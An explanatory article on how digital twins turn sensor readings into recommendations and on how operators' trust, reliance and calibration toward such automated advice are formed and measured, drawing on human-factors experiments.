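# Human trust, automation bias and reliance on digital twin recommendations

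## What a digital twin recommends and what the operator can check

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a pump, a bridge or an aircraft engine, that uses data from the system to update itself as the system changes. Engineers use twins to estimate the condition of equipment, predict how it will behave and, in some cases, recommend what to do about it. The operator, meaning the person who runs the equipment, can accept, change or reject the recommendation. An operator may reject good advice out of distrust, or act on bad advice without looking at the evidence. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine's cue instead of searching for evidence oneself.

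The term "digital twin" came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, and much of the early development focused on tracking wear in airframes and aircraft engines. Factories, power grids, buildings and hospitals now use twins too. *The Need for a Symbiotic Interface for a Digital Twin* (Palmer, Goh and colleagues, 2023) found very little research on how people think and decide with a twin, so most of the evidence on reliance comes from studies of other automated aids and AI advice. How well that evidence applies to twins depends on how a twin produces its recommendations and how much of that process an operator can check.

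### What counts as a digital twin

The international standard *Digital twin* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines a twin as a digital representation of a "target entity", with data connections that let the physical and digital states converge at an appropriate rate. The standard leaves the rate open because different twins need data at different rates. A twin that steers a wind farm needs data in real time, while the twin of an aircraft engine may need an update only after each flight.

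*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as one that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, updates itself with data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions that have some value. To meet the prediction requirement, a twin must be able to issue predictions that go beyond the available data.

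An ordinary simulation describes a type of pump, so it gives the same answer whether the actual pump is new or has run for ten years. A monitoring dashboard displays readings from the actual pump but has no model of what will happen next. A digital twin combines a predictive model with readings from the actual pump. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) gives the usual definitions: people update a "digital model" by hand, a "digital shadow" receives live data from the physical system, and a digital twin exchanges data with the physical system in both directions.

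Researchers disagree about what the return path from the twin to the machine requires. San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, say a true twin needs a continuous two-way flow of information and control. Yet their capability scale includes a "prescriptive" twin, one step below full autonomy, that runs what-if scenarios and ranks recommendations but executes nothing. *Missing Dimensions* (2026) resolves this tension by dropping the requirement for automated control and accepting support for human decisions as enough. The National Academies likewise allow the return path to run through a person. That is the sensible reading for a twin that advises, since the operator closes the loop by acting. The path from the machine to the twin is sometimes manual too. In the interviews for *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance,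 and Operation* (2023), three people described twins with no direct connection to the machine, so staff transferred the data themselves.

Digital twins that recommend actions are still more ambitious than most. According to San and colleagues, most twins in aerospace, energy and infrastructure diagnose and predict. The National Academies committee also heard in several sessions that the publicity around twins currently outweighs the evidence of success.

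De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argued in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026) that the term "digital twin" is used so widely that it risks losing its scientific meaning. They would reserve it for a computational model that people can update, test against intervention and show to fail. The test against intervention is demanding because a model can match a pump's vibration closely for months without representing what causes it, and can still be wrong about what happens when somebody changes something. If the twin forecasts how far the vibration will drop after a crew realigns the shaft, the next day's readings can refute it. Every recommendation depends on a similar forecast of what will happen if the operator takes one action or another.

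### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Suppose a pump sends cooling water through an industrial plant. Its shaft turns in a bearing, and if the bearing seizes, the cooling stops. The pump's digital twin advises the operator either to "replace the bearing now" or to "keep running". Producing that advice takes several steps, and errors can occur at each one.

The twin starts from sensor readings of the pump's vibration, temperature and flow. A sensor can drift, so that its readings rise even though the pump hasn't changed. The plant may also replace a sensor with a cheaper, noisier one. *A Human-centered Framework to Update Digital Twins* (Denno and Kibira, 2023) describes telling a real change in the machine from a failed sensor as a persistent challenge. Its examples come from the maintenance of production equipment, which is close to the pump's case. Data can also arrive late or not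 at all. Lam and colleagues warn that lost or unsynchronised data can produce incorrect outputs, especially where conditions change fast. Unless the screen shows the time of the last reading, an operator cannot tell whether the twin reflects the pump's condition this morning or last night.

Next comes the state estimate. Nobody can directly measure the wear inside a running bearing, so the twin has to infer it. In one common method the model first predicts what the sensors ought to read, and then corrects itself by some share of the difference:

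*new estimate = predicted state + weight × (actual reading − predicted reading)*

The weight expresses how far the designers rely on the sensor rather than the model. If it is high, a drifting sensor makes the estimate drift too, and if it is low, the twin is slow to register real damage. A worn bearing, a misaligned shaft and vapour bubbles in the water can all raise the vibration, and whatever the weight, the readings may not be enough to identify the cause. Mathematicians call reasoning back from effects to causes an inverse problem, and the National Academies list inverse problems without a determinate answer among the challenges for digital twins.

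The twin starts from the estimated state and runs its model forward once for each option, under assumptions about load and water temperature. The fit between model and machine matters most in this step, called what-if simulation. As parts wear and crews replace them, a model that matched the pump when it was new eventually stops matching it. Engineers test the fit by validation, which means determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. For an ordinary simulation, they can largely do this once. The National Academies conclude that a twin needs continual validation, because an ageing machine can enter states far from any that its builders checked. A heatwave that pushed the pump beyond every flow rate in its records would have the same effect, and the twin would keep producing forecasts outside the range in which anybody had validated them.

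Forecasting is also harder when the answer is needed quickly or the event is rare. Detailed models that engineers trust are often too slow for the decision, so developers substitute a simplified "surrogate" model. The National Academies note that a surrogate has to predict well across all the decisions being compared as well as across the states of the machine. Because failures are rare, a well-run plant provides few examples of seized bearings to learn from, and the usual technique of simulating many random futures becomes extremely inefficient when only a tiny fraction of them contain a failure. A twin may therefore be very good at forecasting normal operation but much weaker at predicting when a bearing will fail.

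To rank the options, the twin needs a measure of what is better. Certification rules in engineering often use the probability of failure, which ignores how bad the failure would be. Finance often uses the average loss across the worst share of outcomes. An option that looks acceptable on the first measure can look poor on the second. The National Academies also raise the case of a twin built to optimise one quantity and later adapted to a decision with different goals. If the pump's twin was first built to save electricity, its ranking may still favour options that do so. The top-ranked option may also be impossible to carry out. The committee gives the example of a recommendation for daily chemotherapy infusions that would overwhelm the hospital system. At the plant, the stores might hold no spare bearing, or the standby pump might be dismantled.

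The recommendation comes last and leaves out much of the preceding detail. An operator sees the same "Replace the bearing now" whether the twin found a large or a tiny difference between the options. The National Academies want a twin's output to include the confidence level of its prediction, though they acknowledge that methods of showing uncertainty to users still need work. Operators can also mishandle correct output. Lam and colleagues list misreading the output, responding too slowly and taking the wrong action among the risks of having a person in the loop, and they say overload, insufficient training and unclear interfaces make those risks worse.

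### Four roles, and what remains for the human

How much of this chain belongs to the twin varies from plant to plant. Agrawal, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin*, a group of construction researchers and practising engineers, collected more than 80 functions that people expect of twins and sorted them into four roles, in the order in which a task calls for them. Any role that the twin does not play falls to a person. Applied to the pump, the division looks like this:

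| Role | The twin's part | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Gathers and cleans the sensor readings | Noticing what no sensor measures, such as an odd noise or a leak |
| Analyst | Estimates the wear and forecasts the bearing's remaining life | Judging whether the estimate fits the other evidence |
| Decision maker | Compares the two options and recommends one | Choosing, with knowledge of spares, staff and production plans |
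| Action executor | None | Stopping the pump for a repair, or leaving it on |

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish five levels of automation within each role. The first is fully manual. At the second, the twin assists with routine situations, meaning those that explicit rules can cover, and at the third it handles them alone. At the fourth, it also assists with non-routine situations, and at the fifth it handles those alone too.

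In their case study, a manager who installed wind turbines wanted a digital twin to prevent cranes from tipping over on weak soil. The original plan was for the twin to judge the soil's strength by itself, within a minute of data collection and with a reliability of at least 99.99 per cent. The team then found that it had no data on soil after heavy rain or snow, so it dropped non-routine cases from the plan. The developers later reported that machine learning would come nowhere near the required reliability even in routine cases. The final twin only gathers and handles routine data, while people still do the analysis, make the decision and operate the crane. Even so, it cut the time for the soil calculation from about eight weeks to two or three days.

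The evidence for the framework is limited to feedback from 11 experts over some 40 meetings, two larger presentations and this one case. It shows that practitioners found the roles useful for planning, but it doesn't measure how well people perform in the roles that remain to them. Agrawal and colleagues call the four categories almost certainly a gross simplification, and the pump case doesn't fit them neatly because the twin ranks the options and the operator chooses, so both take part in the decision. Pollick, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Position Paper*, point out the same overlap in an earlier review of published twins, where both humans and twins "decide". That review also lists a human role of supervision, in which the person verifies a decision without being responsible for it. An operator who always confirms what the twin proposes has in effect moved into that role, even if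 the job description says otherwise.

### What the operator can check

Before acting on the advice, the pump's operator can test it by opening the raw vibration data, walking over to listen to the pump, or ordering an inspection. These checks take different amounts of time and money, and they can expose different errors.

Checking the raw data takes a few minutes and can reveal a fault in the twin's later steps, for instance if the twin shows rapid wear while the vibration has been flat for weeks. But the raw data come from the same sensor that feeds the twin. If that sensor has drifted, the raw data and the recommendation will agree but both will be wrong. Listening to the pump doesn't depend on the sensor, so it is a more independent check. It is also cruder, because early damage may be inaudible and a noisy pump may have some other fault. An inspection is the most conclusive of these checks,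 but it takes skilled labour and may require stopping the pump, which is a good part of the expense that "keep running" was supposed to avoid.

All three checks miss some of the twin's errors. An operator can't tell by listening that the ranking is based on an outdated repair cost, or that the forecast is based on a cooler summer than the actual one. To catch such errors, the operator needs to see the twin's assumptions, and the designers decided long before whether the screen would show them.

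### When the advice is right

Judging whether the operator was right to follow the twin requires a standard for whether the twin was right. For the pump, the standard can be whether the bearing would last until the next planned shutdown, when the crew could change it cheaply. "Replace the bearing now" is right if the bearing would otherwise fail before that date. If it would last, the right recommendation is "keep running". A plant that cannot tolerate any failure might use a stricter rule and count "keep running" as wrong whenever the damage has passed a certain limit. Either rule works as long as someone chooses it before looking at the results.

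By this standard, whether a recommendation is right depends only on the bearing, not on how well the twin reasoned. A drifting sensor can trigger a replacement that happens to be necessary. A twin that correctly estimates a low risk of failure will still sometimes advise "keep running" on a bearing that fails. One case therefore reveals little about a twin, and judging its performance requires a record of many.

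Such a record is harder to collect for "replace the bearing now" than for "keep running". If the operator follows the advice to keep running, staff can wait to see whether the bearing fails. If the operator replaces it, somebody has to take the old bearing apart and estimate how long it would have lasted.

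## Trust, reliance and calibration

An operator who receives a new recommendation from a digital twin seldom has a long record of the twin's earlier cases and may not have time to check the recommendation. The decision then depends partly on how much the operator expects the twin to help, which psychologists call trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most researchers now use this definition. The pump's operator is uncertain because they can't easily look inside the bearing, and vulnerable because a seized bearing would do harm if the twin were wrong.

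### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. Lee and See connect it to trust using Ajzen and Fishbein's general model of attitudes, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. For example, the pump's operator may believe that the twin caught the last two worn bearings, expect it to be right again, decide to follow it, and stop the pump. Lack of time, too much effort or a heavy workload can keep the operator from acting on that decision.

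A log of whether operators followed a digital twin's recommendations may not show whether they trusted it. Suppose a night-shift operator distrusts the twin because it has raised several false alarms. It now advises switching to the standby pump within ten minutes, while two other machines need attention. The operator has no time to open the vibration data and switches over, so anyone reading the log would see reliance and might infer trust. A day-shift colleague trusts the twin completely, but the plant's procedure requires an inspection before any unplanned stop. When the twin recommends replacing the bearing now, the colleague leaves the pump on until the technician arrives, which looks like distrust in the log.

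Trustworthiness is how well the twin actually performs under current conditions. It can change while trust and reliance stay the same. When a sensor starts to drift, the twin's advice gets worse that day, but the operator's opinion of it may not change for months.

Some researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. Others have equated trust with the behaviour itself. Lee and See object that anyone who counts reliance as trust will also count the effects of workload and self-confidence as trust, and would therefore class the night-shift operator as trusting.

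In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms for how people treat automation. "Use" is the choice to switch automation on or leave it off. "Misuse" is when people rely on automation when they shouldn't, and "disuse" is when they reject it though it would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation failed, until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the automation. For example, a plant might make the digital twin's advice compulsory and dismiss the technicians who used to listen to the pumps. Its operators might then follow wrong advice every week, but training them to trust the twin less would not address the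 cause.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

For the pump's twin, the performance record might show that it flagged five of the last six worn bearings. This record will be short because failures are so rare. An operator understands something about the twin's process if they know that it infers wear from vibration, which a misaligned shaft also produces. Information about purpose might include the fact that engineers first built the twin to save electricity and later adapted it to maintenance.

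According to Lee and See, trust is fragile when it rests on only one of these bases and can be quite robust when it rests on several. For example, a pump operator who knows only the twin's record can interpret a miss only as a sign that the twin is bad. An operator who also understands the twin's method may trace the miss to a drifting sensor and keep trusting the twin on pumps whose sensors are sound.

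Trust between people often starts from reliable behaviour and grows into faith. Lee and See report that Muir and Moray found the opposite order with automation: participants who had read a description of its purpose began with a high level of faith and paid attention to its predictability later. Operators who first learn about a digital twin from a supplier's presentation may well start with faith too.

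Lee and See also hold that trust is partly a feeling. They quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's 1988 book who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, until computers moved the work to a control room. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," the operator said. A twin can put its user in the same position, with better numbers than before but fewer of the cues that used to give the user confidence in them.

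In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published between 2002 and 2013 to explain why trust varies. They found three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general inclination to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty and workload. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and experienced with it. Two operators on the same shift can therefore trust the same digital twin to different degrees, and one operator's trust can differ between a quiet morning and an alarm.

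A trusting disposition is different from gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Whether or not that is the explanation, a plant would gain little by screening out applicants who say they trust automation.

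### How trust changes

In 1992, Lee and Moray ran one of the first experiments to follow trust over time. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic control. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials, and a pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each fault. Lee and Moray then modelled the trust rating on each trial from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In the model, one fault can lower trust for several trials after the pump has recovered, because each rating depends partly on the one before it.

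An experiment with two faults in 50 trials shows little about trust in an aid that is often wrong. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, therefore tested trust with many more errors. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures side by side and had to pick the one they had seen before. They chose alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. After each trial, they marked their trust on a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group.

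The average change in trust depended on more than whether the advice was right:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, even for people whose aid failed in 12 of the 40 trials. On average, it took about three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. If the same ratio held elsewhere, trust would stay roughly level in an aid that was right three times out of four and fall steadily in a less reliable one.

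The table also shows an outcome bias, a tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when its wrong advice led a person from a right answer to a wrong one, but only 3.7 when the person ignored the advice, although the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this finding disconcerting, since the outcome doesn't depend only on the aid. In the pump's case, a wrong "keep running" might do no damage because the standby pump happened to take over. The operator may then forgive an error that will be expensive next time. When the advice was right, trust rose about equally whether or not people took it.

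People also judged the aid against their own performance, a contrast effect. Correct advice raised trust more among people who had first been wrong (+1.9) than among those who had first been right (+1.2). The corresponding difference for wrong advice (5.0 points against 4.2) was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that an experienced operator who usually reaches the right diagnosis alone would give the twin little credit for agreeing.

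The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these steps, but it did affect final trust, because a less reliable aid produced more downward steps. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70 per cent group, 74 in the 80 per cent group and 82 in the 90 per cent group.

The aid in that experiment analysed the same pictures as the person, but other aids check work the person has already done, such as a camera system that checks the contents of a bottle a pharmacist has filled. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such an aid wrongly confirms a mistake. They gave 35 students 60 puzzles in which one of five drawings showed the same three-dimensional object as a reference picture, but from another angle. The student picked a drawing, the aid displayed the object it had recognised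 in that drawing, and the student then judged whether the choice was right or wrong.

Students received false reassurance when they had chosen wrongly and the aid mistook the drawing for the reference object. Their final answers were right in 24.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 62.7 per cent when the aid misread a wrong choice as some other object. Students also decided faster after false reassurance, in 3.3 seconds instead of 4.8. Once the screen had revealed the correct answer, trust fell by an average of 7.0 points after false reassurance and 0.8 after the other kind of error.

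Part of the gap arose because the two errors were not equally misleading. An aid that recognised the wrong object still correctly indicated that the student's choice didn't match the reference. Kim and colleagues nevertheless identify a hazard that applies to digital twins when operators enter their own judgements into the model. For example, an operator might enter "worn bearing" as the cause of a vibration when the shaft is really misaligned. If the twin's forecast, based on that assumption, matches the readings fairly well, the operator could take the match as confirmation.

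Participants in both experiments learned within seconds whether they had been right, but the pump's operator may wait weeks to find out, or never find out. Trust in a twin probably changes more slowly than these ratings did and in response to weaker evidence, such as whether the twin agrees with the operator or whether a shift passed without trouble.

### Trust against self-confidence

An operator can trust the twin a good deal and still prefer his or her own judgement. In further work with the simulated pasteurisation plant, published in 1994, Lee and Moray concluded that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand, and take over when it doesn't. By this rule, a veteran and a less confident trainee who trust the pump's twin equally could treat its advice differently.

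Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the rule directly with 80 students in a simulated quality-control task. The students judged by the length of bars whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red "sort out" or a green "pass". The researchers used an index called *d′*, where higher is better, to measure how well the students and the aids told faulty products from intact ones. The students scored 1.79 alone. One group had an aid that was better than they were (2.6), and the other had a worse one (1.05).

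If people relied on an aid only when they trusted it more than themselves, the students with the worse aid would have ignored it. They followed it part of the time anyway, and their score fell to about 1.6. Students with the better aid trusted it as much as themselves, although it was clearly superior. Students who received no feedback on their decisions scored only 2.0, well below what the aid would have scored alone.

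Trust after training predicted how far people later followed the green cues, with a correlation of 0.31, but not the red ones. Self-confidence predicted neither. The correlation between trust and following green cues accounts for about a tenth of the differences between people. It may overstate the relationship because the calculation combined the two groups, and students with the better aid both trusted it more and followed it more.

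Among students with the better aid, feedback affected reliance more than reported trust. Those who learned after each decision whether they had been right followed the green cues about twice as strongly as those who didn't, and reached a score of 2.5. The two groups' trust ratings were almost the same (3.4 and 3.3 on a five-point scale).

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they give some weight to its view and some to their own regardless of who is better. Their guess fits the data, but the experiment did not test it. The students had known the task for less than an hour, so the comparison of trust with self-confidence may still matter in jobs where people have years of experience. The contrast effect in the picture experiment also casts doubt on whether trust and self-confidence are separate quantities that people weigh at the end, because people's own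 success or failure was already affecting how much their trust in the aid grew.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. If a pump's digital twin gives the right advice in nine cases out of ten and the operator expects about that, the operator's trust is calibrated. An operator who expects the twin never to fail overtrusts it, and one who expects it to be right only half the time undertrusts it.

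Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the plant fits a cheaper, noisier sensor and the share of the twin's recommendations that are correct drops from 95 to 60 per cent. An operator whose expectation falls only from 80 to 75 per cent has poor resolution. Over a year with equal time on each sensor, the operator's average expectation would equal the twin's average accuracy, but the operator would have trusted the twin too little with the good sensor and too much with the bad one.

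Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular moments. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each part of the system on its own merits, and might rely on the twin's estimate of wear while doubting its ranking of repair costs. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. The operator would trust the twin less during a heatwave that pushed the pump outside the range for which the twin was validated, and would trust it as much as before once the weather cooled.

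Trust that is calibrated only on average gives little protection against wrong advice. If a twin is right in 80 per cent of cases and an operator accepts a random 80 per cent of its recommendations, trust appears to match capability perfectly. Yet the operator accepts 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejects 20 per cent of the right ones. Resolution and specificity help an operator identify and reject the wrong recommendations.

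Engineers also use "calibration" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the calibration of trust. A model's probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the model predicts. If a twin gives each of 100 bearings an 80 per cent chance of survival, about 80 should survive. Whether the probabilities are calibrated in this sense does not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) simulated two AI advisers, one calibrated and one overconfident. Both displayed a confidence between 50 and 95 per cent with each answer. For the calibrated AI, this figure was the true chance of being right, while for the overconfident AI the true chance was generally lower. The calibrated AI was right in 71 per cent of cases and the overconfident one in 64 per cent.

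Improving the calibration of a digital twin's probabilities is worthwhile, but it doesn't by itself correct the operator's expectations. An operator can overtrust a well-calibrated twin, for example by reading "70 per cent" as a promise. Operators can also have calibrated trust in an overconfident twin if they have learned to discount its figures.

### What a trust questionnaire can show

Researchers need to measure trust to tell whether it is calibrated, and they usually do so with questionnaires. The best known is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, in which respondents rate 12 statements on a seven-point scale. Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the rest are favourable statements about qualities such as dependability and integrity. Muir and Moray's scale focuses more on the machine's behaviour, including how predictable it is and how well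 it does its job. A later instrument, the Trust in Automation questionnaire, covers six aspects, including competence, predictability and what users think of the developers' intentions. Other scales measure only the general propensity to trust machines, and many experiments use a single rating.

Some of the wording in the Jian checklist suits a digital twin badly. Respondents judge whether the system is "deceptive" or "underhanded", and an operator may not know how to apply these words to a pump model. Familiarity counts as favourable, although a person can distrust a system because they know it well.

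Trust scores also have no natural unit. A score of six out of seven cannot be called too high or too low for a twin that is right 90 per cent of the time, because no standard links scores to reliability. Even the shape of the relationship between reliability and trust scores depends on the measure used. In the study by Yang and colleagues, participants gave a single trust rating and also completed the Jian checklist and the Muir and Moray scale at the end. The single rating differed most between the groups with 70 and 80 per cent reliability, while both questionnaires differed most between 80 and 90. Each group had only about 25 people, so chance may account for some of this. Questionnaire scores are safer for comparing groups or following one person over time than for judging that an operator trusts a twin too much.

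Answers to trust questionnaires may also have little to do with what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) examined this for the US Army in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen military aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70 per cent reliable and two with automation that was 90 per cent reliable. They filled in a propensity questionnaire beforehand and the Jian checklist after every trial.

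Aviators with a higher propensity to trust also scored higher on the checklist. Neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. Their use of automation did vary by task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, they handed over resource management 59 times, tracking 51, communications 25 and system monitoring 24. They followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between belief and behaviour and conclude that questionnaires alone are a poor way to predict how aviators will use automation.

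Srinivasan and Thomason found the opposite with AI advice. They gave 60 lay people science questions and 20 doctors cases to diagnose, in runs of 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The higher their last trust rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three settings. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40 per cent otherwise.

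Those correlations look stronger than they are because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of all participants in a setting, grouped them by trust rating and correlated the ratings with the average behaviour in each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust ratings can have a 0.9 correlation with group averages and still predict one doctor's next decision quite poorly. Participants who always give high ratings also contribute more cases at the top of the scale, and they may differ from the others in skill. The result still supports the claim that misplaced reliance was more common at the extremes of trust.

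The aviation study had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and behaviour. The aviators also gave the automation a single overall trust score after the trial, although their behaviour differed sharply from task to task. An aviator may have trusted the automation to track a target but not to answer the radio, and one score cannot show that difference. Srinivasan and Thomason collected trust ratings just before the next decision and for a single type of task, which makes trust much more likely to predict behaviour.

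The doctors also handled one case at a time and had no other tasks, whereas the aviators juggled four tasks and took help where they needed it. Both results can be right. Reported trust may predict reliance when people are free to act on it, and matter less when workload determines how much they rely on help. An operator's situation is closer to the doctors' when they are reviewing maintenance advice on a quiet afternoon, and closer to the aviators' during a plant upset.

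In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers at work in an actual control room. Each had at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. The signallers monitored the system and intervened when they expected it to make a poor decision. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and a 19-statement questionnaire measured their trust. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly than colleagues at the same workstation that they trusted the system and understood how it worked. Trust was unrelated to time spent monitoring.

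This is closer to a digital twin than a picture puzzle is, since experts were working with live data from real infrastructure. However, the main comparison was between only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot, and Balfe and colleagues tested so many statements that a few differences would probably have appeared by chance. The observer also recorded only that a signaller stepped in, not whether the automatic route would have been worse, so the data cannot show whether signallers who rarely intervened had well-placed trust or were missing errors.

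Trust ratings can still be useful without being precise predictors. In follow-up experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add arguments for its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons for doubt when it was above 8. Reliance errors in those situations fell by 9 to 38 per cent with the supporting arguments and by 19 to 36 per cent with the reasons for doubt. They also tried estimating trust from the record of earlier answers instead of using ratings, but the best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust. A plant estimating its operators' trust from the twin's log would probably have similar trouble.

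Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas but object that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how good the AI is and counts how often people follow it. Some researchers then treat that count as evidence about trust, and others treat it as evidence about reliance. Definitions sometimes encourage this. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a match between trust and capability, and adds that the absence of misuse and disuse reflects it. However, the night-shift operator showed no disuse despite having no trust.

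The criticism is sound for studies that infer trust from agreement. It is weaker against the aviation, signalling and diagnosis studies, which recorded trust and behaviour separately and so could detect a difference between them. The gap that Ranes and colleagues report could not have appeared if researchers had measured trust by acceptance.

Benk and Sokol also object more broadly that calibration assumes somebody can determine whether the advice was correct, and that the options and goals are fixed. They call decisions that meet these conditions "small-world" problems and accept that calibration works for them. In "large-world" problems, people don't know all the options or possible consequences, and their goals may change. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about the shorter path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips. The hiker's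 trust in the AI was justified, but the advice covered only part of the decision the hiker faced. They concede that judging a decision by its process instead of its outcome will seem absurd to many people when somebody has been hurt.

Once the plant has chosen a rule for what counts as right, much of the pump's case is a small-world problem. This changes if the operator thinks of an option that the twin never compared, such as running the pump at half load until the planned shutdown. An operator who does this rejects the recommendation to replace the bearing now, and a study that counts acceptances would record distrust. But the operator may have fully trusted the twin's wear estimate and used it to work out that at half load the bearing would last until the shutdown.

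## Why digital twins can attract too much trust, or too little

Operators can trust a digital twin more or less than its performance justifies, and both mistakes have a cost. Lam and colleagues argue that over-reliance on a twin can erode operators' awareness of what is happening, while too much manual intervention slows the response. Four features of twins could lead operators to expect too much. Experiments on the first used other kinds of display, and the case for the rest is mostly argument:

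| Feature | How it could cause overtrust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic display | A lifelike picture seems easier to read than it is | Tested on other systems |
| Live data link | Operators start to treat the model as the machine itself | Only argued |
| Advice and evidence from the same sensors | A faulty sensor makes wrong advice look well supported | Only argued |
| Forecasts of options that nobody tries | An unnecessary repair looks like a success | Only argued |

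### Realistic displays

Many twins show the machine as a three-dimensional image. The pump's twin might show a shaft turning inside a transparent casing, with the worn bearing in red. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the title term for people's misplaced faith in their ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace this faith to the belief that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. But the brain samples only a little of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, so people misread a lifelike display much as they misread a real scene.

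Smallman and St. John's evidence came from displays for the US Navy. Users preferred small, realistic models of ships and aircraft to abstract symbols and expected to perform better with them, but they identified the symbols more accurately. Real aircraft often look alike, whereas a designer can make symbols as different as necessary. People also misjudged distances in perspective views, where depth shrinks faster than width. They assume both shrink at the same rate, so they underestimate distances towards the back. Smallman and St. John found this error in 71 per cent of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students.

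In two later experiments, people planned a hidden route across terrain shown on a screen with varying realism. They generally expected to need more realism than they did, and less detail made the overall shape of the land easier to see. People with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, while those with low ability needed explicit feedback. Operators of a digital twin may get very little such feedback.

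These studies measured which displays people preferred and how well they performed with them. Faith in one's own reading of a picture (naive realism) could lead to faith in the model behind it (overtrust in a twin). On the pump's screen, the casing comes from design drawings and the wear is an estimate, but both look equally certain. Still, an operator could like the picture and doubt the recommendation. The Navy studies did not test whether realism makes people accept advice.

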